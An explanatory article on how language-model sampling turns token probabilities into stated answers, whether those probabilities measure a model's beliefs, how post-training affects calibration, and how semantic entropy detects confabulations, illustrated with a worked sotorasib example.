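# Random sampling and the gap between what a language model finds probable and what it states

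## How does a language model turn probabilities into a stated answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and estimates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Because the network only produces probabilities, *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes language models as "not inherently generative". A separate procedure, called decoding, picks the next fragment. The most common decoding procedures pick at random, using the network's probabilities as the odds.

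The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that names Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland on one run and Glasgow on another, purely because of random sampling. Both answers are ordinary sentences, so a user can't tell from the wording if the model gave the answer a low probability.

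### Tokens, logits and the draw

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token is typically three or four characters long, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). How a text splits depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers changing Claude versions, the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than before.

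Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, lay out what happens next. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that work out how the tokens bear on one another, and ends with one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. For a token $k$ with logit $x_k$:

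$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive and keeps the order, and the division makes them sum to one. $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that already had most of it, while one above 1 evens out the probabilities. As $T$ grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature effectively means using another language model. This is a good reason not to treat any one set of probabilities as the model's own, although the set at $T = 1$ is the best candidate because, as Keeling and Street point out, developers typically train at that value.

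The system then picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling uses what Keeling and Street describe as a "weighted lottery", in which a token with probability 0.2 is picked one time in five. The system appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which computes a new list, and this repeats until the reply ends. In Keeling and Street's example, someone asks who directed *Fight Club*. Sampling may return "David" and then, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher". If it had first returned "Quentin", the network would have computed its next list from a text containing "Quentin", and "Tarantino" would very likely have followed. One unlucky draw can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when every later token is probable.

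Sampling each token from the whole vocabulary tends to produce poor text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled this way from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and a news story about unicorns in the Andes turned into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together are chosen too often. Searching for the most probable text worked no better, as the model continued the same story by repeating the name of a Mexican university.

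They proposed cutting off the tail before sampling. Top-p sampling, which they introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. An older rule, top-k sampling, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Under either rule, the decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread widely and fewer when it is concentrated, while top-k always keeps the same number. After "the capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so a $k$ of 50 also keeps 49 bad candidates. After "she opened the", hundreds of nouns are plausible, so a small $k$ excludes good ones.

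Developers can no longer adjust sampling settings on some recent models. Anthropic rejects requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a request with a temperature of 0.1 returned an error because the model supported only the default value of 1.

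### A drug question with three answers

Farquhar and colleagues report that a language model, given identical instructions each time, sometimes named the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. KRAS is a gene that often mutates in cancers, and the codes describe changes to its protein. G12C replaces the glycine at position 12 with cysteine, G12D replaces it with aspartate, and G12V replaces it with valine. Kano (2026), in *Precision Targeting of KRAS-Mutant Cancers*, explains that sotorasib works by bonding to that cysteine, which a G12D tumour lacks. The FDA, the US drug regulator, therefore approved the drug for cancers in which an approved test has found the G12C mutation. Kano also lists G12D and G12V, each one letter different from the right answer, among the common KRAS mutations. They therefore appear in the same literature as G12C,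 which is probably why a model rates them as plausible.

Suppose a model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and, in this invented example, the logits for the next token are 5.00 for C, 3.75 for D and 3.05 for V, with all others far lower. At temperature 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Probabilities at other temperatures can be computed from these, because dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At temperature 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.85 keeps C and D, because C alone has a probability of 0.70 and the two together have 0.90.

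| Decoding (invented probabilities) | G12C | G12D | G12V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |

G12C is the leading answer because the model gives it the most probability when different wordings of the same answer are counted together. G12D and G12V are minority answers. At temperature 1, three replies in ten state a minority answer, in the same words as the other seven except for the final letter. A user who reads "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" cannot see that the answer had a probability of 0.20. Some companies let developers request the probabilities along with the text, but not always. They were not available for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. Truncation does not reliably protect the user either.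 In the last row of the table, it removes G12V but makes G12D slightly more common.

A minority answer can be correct. A model trained on bad sources might give G12D a probability of 0.70 and G12C 0.20, and then the correct answer would appear only occasionally. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number used to initialize the random sampling). G12D is a confabulation when it comes from the model in the table, but a model that gives G12D every time is making a different kind of error, probably one it learned in training.

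### Whole sentences and long replies

The sotorasib example turned on a single letter, but a reply is a long series of draws. Herbold and Lemmerich picture the possibilities as a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token and carries that token's probability, and sampling is a random walk from the root outwards. The probability of a whole reply $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities along its path:

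$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i},\, x)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Such products shrink fast. Keeling and Street work out the case of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, which comes to about 0.000014. Almost any reply of some length is thus a rare string, including the good ones, and the rarity of the string says very little about how probable its answer is.

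The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that gives it, which is how Farquhar and colleagues define the probability of a meaning. In an invented example, a model begins "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" with probability 0.6 and "The target is KRAS G12" with probability 0.4, and after either opening it adds the correct final letter, C, with probability 0.70. The two correct sentences then have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.28. Neither reaches one half, but together they give the answer G12C a probability of 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues use such sums to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers to one question differ in meaning.

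Some models reason before they reply. Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, produces "thinking" text by default before the visible reply, and it generates that text in the same loop. If such a model answers G12C in 70% of runs, that figure is a share across all the reasoning it might have produced. In one run, the model may have settled on G12D in its reasoning before it writes the final letter, and the probability of D at that point may be close to 1. Looking only at the last token would then make a minority answer seem nearly certain.

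The longer a reply is, the more likely it is to contain a minority claim, meaning one that the model would usually have put differently. Suppose a reply makes 20 separate claims, and each has a 95% chance of coming out in its leading version, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so about 64% of such replies contain at least one minority claim, and the average is one per reply. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write paragraph-length biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, about seven from each. At the same hypothetical 95%, a text with seven claims has about a 30% chance of containing at least one minority claim.

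The 64% figure rests on the weak assumption that the claims are independent. Each claim becomes part of the input for the next, so a biography that states the wrong profession is likely to go on to state the wrong employer. If minority claims make each other more likely in this way, they are concentrated in fewer replies and the 64% falls. The average stays at one per reply as long as each claim keeps its overall 95% probability.

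### Minority answers and improbable answers

An answer with a fairly high probability can still be a minority answer if a rival's probability is higher. If the model gave G12C a probability of 0.55 and G12D 0.45, G12D would be a minority answer but not an especially improbable one.

A model's most probable answer can also have a low probability. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta, for the function of STARD10, a protein that carries lipids. Four answers each gave a different function: inhibiting a signalling pathway, regulating the cell's internal skeleton, taking part in the recombination of chromosomes, and lipid metabolism, which was the closest. If thirty such functions shared the probability and the most probable had 0.08 (an invented figure), the model would give 92% of its probability to other answers.

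Randomness therefore does not fully explain the gap between the probabilities and the stated answer. Greedy decoding commits to one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable answer. When it does find that answer, it would give the same answer on every run, and the user would see perfect consistency even though the answer has a probability of only 0.08.

### Credence, honesty and assertion

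In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that sotorasib targets G12C has a credence of 0.70 that it does. Softmax outputs also run from 0 to 1, but they are assigned to tokens, not propositions, and whether they count as credences is disputed.

A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker thinks. Keeling and Street find that AI developers use the word "honest" for both giving accurate information and being honest about one's own internal state. If a model gives G12D a probability of 0.70 but happens to draw G12C, the correct answer, its reply is truthful, but it is much less clear that the reply is honest.

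An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true. A pharmacist makes an assertion when telling a customer what a drug treats, but an actor who speaks the same line on stage does not.

When random sampling produces "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", the sentence reads as an assertion even if the model gave most of its probability to a different answer. The claim might still be the model's, or it might be nobody's. The user got a flat statement when the probabilities supported at most a guess, and those who might be responsible for that wording include the company that trained the model, whoever chose the decoding settings, and the person who passed the answer on.

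## Do a model's answer probabilities measure what it believes?

When a model gives G12D a probability of 0.20 and then states it without qualification, the statement departs from what the model believes only if the model has degrees of belief and the 0.20 reflects them. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, although the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may generally give false results.

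When researchers write that a model is "75% confident", Keeling and Street take them to be ascribing a mental state that helps to cause the model's behaviour, as a credence does in a human. They reject two other readings. The phrase could be shorthand for a token probability, but that concerns which token follows a text, while researchers ascribe confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It could also describe a useful signal that engineers have tuned until it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the claims with a score of 80% are true. But many of these researchers want honest models, and a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

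The evidence that models have credences, or degrees of confidence in claims, is thin. Their reports of confidence are weak evidence because they learn in training to mimic people who make such reports. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way through a simulated space described in text, though statistical patterns in language might explain that as well. Researchers have also trained probes, small networks that use a model's internal activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so the activations must carry information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed by detecting a desire whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, and that its success doesn't show that the model attaches a degree of confidence to each claim.

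Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Output probabilities arguably meet the use criterion, since they drive what the model writes, but they have problems with coherence.

### Asking the model and counting its answers

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it, but Keeling and Street object that the reply is randomly sampled like any other. A model with a credence of 0.75 might therefore report a different figure, and it might say "I'm 90% sure" even if most samples would give another answer.

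There is a partial remedy. A stated number consists of digit tokens, and each digit has a probability. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses those probabilities to compute an expected value in place of the single number that the model happened to write, and this performed about as well as asking for the number repeatedly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a single digit $d$, which stands for a band one tenth wide:

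$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Suppose a model would write 9 with probability 0.5, 7 with 0.3 and 4 with 0.2. The expected value is 0.79, but one run in five would give a confidence below one half. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling, but it can't show that the number is a credence. *On the Pitfalls* also describes a fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, that made such numbers better calibrated, but the improvement might reflect a change in what the model believes or only in how it reports.

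Researchers also ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. If it names Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, they infer a credence of about 0.95 in that answer. If it names Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer a credence of about 0.40 in Fincher.

These counts depend on settings outside the network. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the invented sotorasib model's share of G12C replies from 91% to 52%. If the model has a credence, it is presumably stored in the weights, which don't change with the temperature. Top-p sampling causes the same problem, because a $p$ close to 0 makes almost any model look consistent.

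Keeling and Street think a non-arbitrary choice of settings can solve this part of the problem. The settings are temperature 1, the usual training value, and top-p at $p = 1$, which keeps every token at its learned probability. With both, the counts approach the learned distribution as the number of runs grows.

They still see no positive reason to treat how often a model gives an answer as its confidence in that answer. The two settings ensure that the decoder adds no distortion, but they don't explain why a model that is 70% confident in an answer would give it 70% of the time. People usually don't do this. A pharmacist who is 70% sure that sotorasib targets G12C will say G12C every time a customer asks, perhaps with "I think" in front. Anyone who thinks models differ from people here has to explain why.

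### From tokens to propositions

One can also read the probabilities directly, without sampling. Keeling and Street look for a rule, which they call a bridge principle, for deriving a credence in a proposition from the probability of a token. They consider three candidates. In each, $s_X$ is a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny the proposition $X$, and $cr(X)$ is the credence in $X$.

Take an invented model that reads "Does sotorasib target KRAS G12C?" and gives the next token these probabilities:

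| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.52 |
| Sure, absolutely and other affirmatives | 0.12 |
| No and other denials | 0.16 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Unsure | 0.03 |
| Everything else, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of the token "Yes":

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.52. It fails because "Sure" affirms the proposition just as well, and nothing justifies leaving it out.

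The additive principle sums over the set $C_{\text{Yes}}$ of all tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The credence rises to 0.64. The same sum over the denials gives a credence of 0.16 that sotorasib does not target G12C. Credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.80 because the other 0.20 of the probability went to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim.

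The normalised principle drops those other tokens and rescales:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

The result is 0.64 divided by 0.80, or 0.80. The rule reasonably ignores "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also ignores "Probably" and "Unsure", which do. If the probability of "Yes" is relevant because of what "Yes" means, then the probability of "Probably" should be relevant too.

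A more complicated principle could include words like "Probably" and "Unsure", but it would have to combine how probable each word is with how much confidence it expresses. One could count "Yes" as 1, "Probably" as 0.75, "Unsure" as 0.5 and "No" as 0, which gives about 0.78 after dropping the last row. But the researcher would be choosing the 0.75, and a model that answers "Yes" would count as certain. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales.

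Keeling and Street add that another problem would remain even with a perfect list of words. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, but models give different probabilities after each. A principle tied to one prompt arbitrarily favours one wording. Averaging over many paraphrases might help, but they say this would need its own argument for why the average tracks a credence. The problem also seems worse in the models people use. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 was consistently more sensitive to rephrasing than the version without chat training.

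In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much the prompt changes the probability a model gives to the same answer. They collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, then scored each answer after different prompts, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The mean score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling turns one set of scores into the other.

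The form of the answer probably explains some of this. A chat model given a bare question may tend to open with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not the model considers it correct. But that is a reason to distrust the raw score in either setting, and Kim and Kang conclude that there is no neutral context to use as a baseline. Keeling and Street could defend temperature 1 by pointing to training, whereas training gives no comparable reason to prefer one prompt over another.

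### Is temperature 1 special?

The case for temperature 1 depends on what training teaches the model at that temperature. A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the relevant texts continue with C and 30% with D. If the model gives C a probability of $p$ and D the rest, its average penalty is

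$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match how often people write each thing. If 30% of the texts are careless, 0.30 is the right forecast of the text, although the chance that sotorasib targets G12D is nil.

Over many questions, the frequencies of a model's answers may still match how often those answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled repeated replies to each question at temperature 1, had another language model reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. When the most common answer had a share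 of about 70%, it was right about 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose a reason for this calibration. If a base model's leading answer were right only 60% of the time on questions where it gives that answer a 70% probability, the model could lower its training loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely on those questions. Pretraining should already have found such an easy improvement, but only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, and support the other steps with weaker proofs and experiments.

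This comes close to the positive rationale that Keeling and Street found missing, and it favours temperature 1. At that temperature, the sotorasib model's leading answer has a share of 0.70, and if the model is calibrated, such answers are right on about 70% of similar questions. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the share to 0.91 without making the answer right any more often. But the rationale only supports treating the frequencies as forecasts of correctness over many questions. A table of past rainfall can also be calibrated, though it has no beliefs. Also, if most of the relevant text repeats the same mistake, the mechanism should make the model confident in that mistake.

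It also applies only to base models, which almost nobody chats with. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning (further training on how to respond to requests) and usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards replies that earn a high reward. Suppose G12C has a 0.70 chance of earning a reward of 1, G12D 0.20 and G12V 0.10. A model that gives each answer at those frequencies earns 0.54 on average ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$), while a model that always answers G12C earns 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the share of G12C towards 1 even if the evidence supports only 0.70. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

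Measurements before and after post-training fit this picture. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each:

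$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) made the same comparison on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model and test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
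| Qwen3 30B, MMLU (same study) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU (same study) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*) | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro (same study) | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, across their six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants use raised ECE by another 2.7 points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to developers optimising what they measure and generally not measuring calibration.

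Sampling at temperature 1 therefore still reproduces the distribution the model learned. In a base model, that distribution predicts text, and its probabilities are also a fair guide to correctness on many kinds of question. In an assistant, the distribution is closer to a policy for earning reward, and an answer with probability 0.95 may have a much lower chance of being right.

### When the measures disagree

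If asking a model for its confidence, counting its sampled answers and reading its token probabilities all measured the same credence, the three results should rise and fall together. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared them in two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, on questions posed first alone and then with different kinds of evidence. Helpful, correct evidence raised confidence on all three measures. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 0.925 to 0.986 and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%.

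The measures gave different results when the evidence was unreliable. If a passage reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory, token and sampled confidence rose slightly, while stated confidence didn't change significantly. So whether someone else's guess made the model more confident depends on which measure one trusts. Conflicting evidence should lower confidence, but only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. Irrelevant evidence should not change confidence, but GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on the science questions dropped from 0.851 to 0.714.

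*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar split in newer models. Each model answered a question, reported its confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence correlated more strongly with this decision than with whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted abstention only about as well as they separated right answers from wrong ones. In Google's Gemma 4, altering an internal direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

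A person's credence is supposed to both reflect the evidence and guide action. If different quantities do these jobs in a language model, stated confidence seems closer to a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, because it is the one shown to affect behaviour, while token probability seems the better guide to whether the answer is true.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise, and test whether one number per case can predict everything a model says about that case. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

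The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. Each case had 16 prompts, all run at temperature 1. The model was asked for a probability in one prompt, a choice from five levels of likelihood in two, and a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, in the other 13.

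Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. For a threshold of one third, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another offered a bet that would gain two points if the patient was ill and lose one if not. The third counted a missed case as twice as bad as a needless screening.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ in response to prompt $j$, their model is

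$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the prompt and stay the same for all cases. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They assumed that the stated probability scatters around $z$ itself. On cases that they had kept out of the fitting, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

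For the most capable models, the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case made almost no difference. For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate in domains and kinds of question not used in the fitting. Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for making an equivalent decision, but this inconsistency largely disappeared in the strongest model.

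For the best models, the simplest measure, a single stated probability, recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from the other answers. A stated probability is a random draw, as Keeling and Street say, but in capable models it seems to be close enough to the inferred belief to be informative. This is compatible with the poor calibration in the table above, because a model can rank cases well while all its probabilities are too high.

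The results give less support to counting replies as a measure of belief. If the threshold is one third, $\beta_j$ is 5 and the model's belief that a patient is ill is 0.45, the formula gives a probability of about 0.92 that the model recommends screening. Someone who saw about 92% of replies recommend screening might infer that the model is highly confident the patient is ill, although its belief is only 0.45. The $\beta_j$ of 5 is invented, but Smolin and Wilder did find that stronger models come closer to acting on a sharp threshold. Similarly, a model may give its leading answer to a factual question far more often than its confidence in that answer would suggest.

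A sceptic could say that a kidney-risk calculator would also pass the test, since all its recommendations follow from one score, yet few people would call that score a belief. The best reply is probably that the calculator handles one kind of question in one domain, while the language models passed in three domains, with bets, costs and thresholds, and partly without any fitting to the domain being tested. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist would need little further evidence to say that they do. Someone who thinks, as Keeling and Street do, that the issue is whether an inner state causes the behaviour will see good evidence for the best-explanation argument, but not proof.

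### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it replies, its answer has one probability given the reasoning that it happened to write and another across all the reasoning that it might have written. If $x$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ a piece of reasoning, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

In this invented example, the sotorasib model reasons in one of three ways:

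| Reasoning | Share of runs | G12C given this reasoning | G12D given this reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that the drug bonds to cysteine | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Fixes on G12D as a common mutation | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Reaches no clear view | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Across all runs | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In a run that settles on G12D, that answer has a probability of 0.97, but across runs its probability is only 0.26. Both figures hold at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so the sampling settings don't help us decide which figure measures what the model believes.

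For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is not enough evidence. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview a job candidate. They picked eight prompts on which its decision varied, and it said yes in 46% of runs on average. When the reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was no 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. They report sampling at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, settings that Keeling and Street would call distorting, so 46% may not be the rate in the learned distribution.

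They also traced how an answer becomes probable. They took 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. They then copied the reasoning from hinted runs, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. An estimate of the model's confidence would therefore depend on where in the reasoning one measured it.

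Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five stated probabilities from each, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain. To keep the model from committing to a number early, the initial prompt didn't ask for one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in the stated probabilities for the same case.

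Half of the variance doesn't matter if a model's answers for a patient all lie between 8% and 12%, but it matters a great deal if they run from 10% to 80%. The other half includes variation from a second round of reasoning as well as noise in the final number, because the prompt that asked for the probability told the model to reason first.

Smolin and Wilder also predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and the reverse, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, but those that followed different reasoning still had some predictive power. So some of the belief seems to belong to the weights and some to the instance, meaning the weights together with the text currently in the context window. This test doesn't settle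 whether the instance is also what asserts the answer.

At least in mathematics, the answer a model reaches most often across many lines of reasoning tends to be more accurate than the answer from a single run. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cut reasoning off at intermediate points, had the model finish from each, and took the most common result. This beat the original final answer by up to 13% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. But the share of runs that reach an answer is not a calibrated probability either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering broke calibration even in base models. They had predicted this because a model can't easily predict which answer its reasoning will lead to before writing the reasoning out.

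## What does disagreement between samples show, and what does it miss?

Disagreement between runs can warn of an error, even if the share of runs that end in a given answer is not a credence. If a model names three different targets for sotorasib in ten attempts, at least two of the three are wrong, so anyone who has seen only one of them has reason to check it. Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure of this disagreement, semantic entropy, and showed that it predicts many of a model's errors. It can't predict errors that a model repeats on every attempt, and later evidence suggests that these are common.

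### Computing semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model each question ten times, changing only the random seed, and requested a single brief, complete sentence in reply.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The answers are judged in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to a question about the French capital, even though "Paris" is not a statement by itself. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to classify the relation between two answers to a question as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The algorithm takes the answers in order, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none match.

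Each cluster is then assigned a probability. If the developer exposes token probabilities, one can add up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues first average each answer's log-probability over its tokens so that length alone doesn't make an answer look less likely, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. Without token probabilities, one can use the share of answers in each cluster, so a cluster with seven of the ten answers gets a probability of 0.7. The two methods performed about equally well.

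The last step is to compute the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $c$ a cluster. Suppose that seven answers say G12C, two say G12D and one says G12V. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. A model that chose evenly among about 2.2 answers would have the same entropy ($e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$). If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero.

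| Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Share of minority answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 | 0% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | No leading answer |

Entropy rises with the number of different answers as well as with how evenly they share the probability, so it doesn't measure how likely a user is to get a minority answer. Ten samples split six and four have lower entropy than ten split seven, two and one, although the first set has four minority answers and the second has three.

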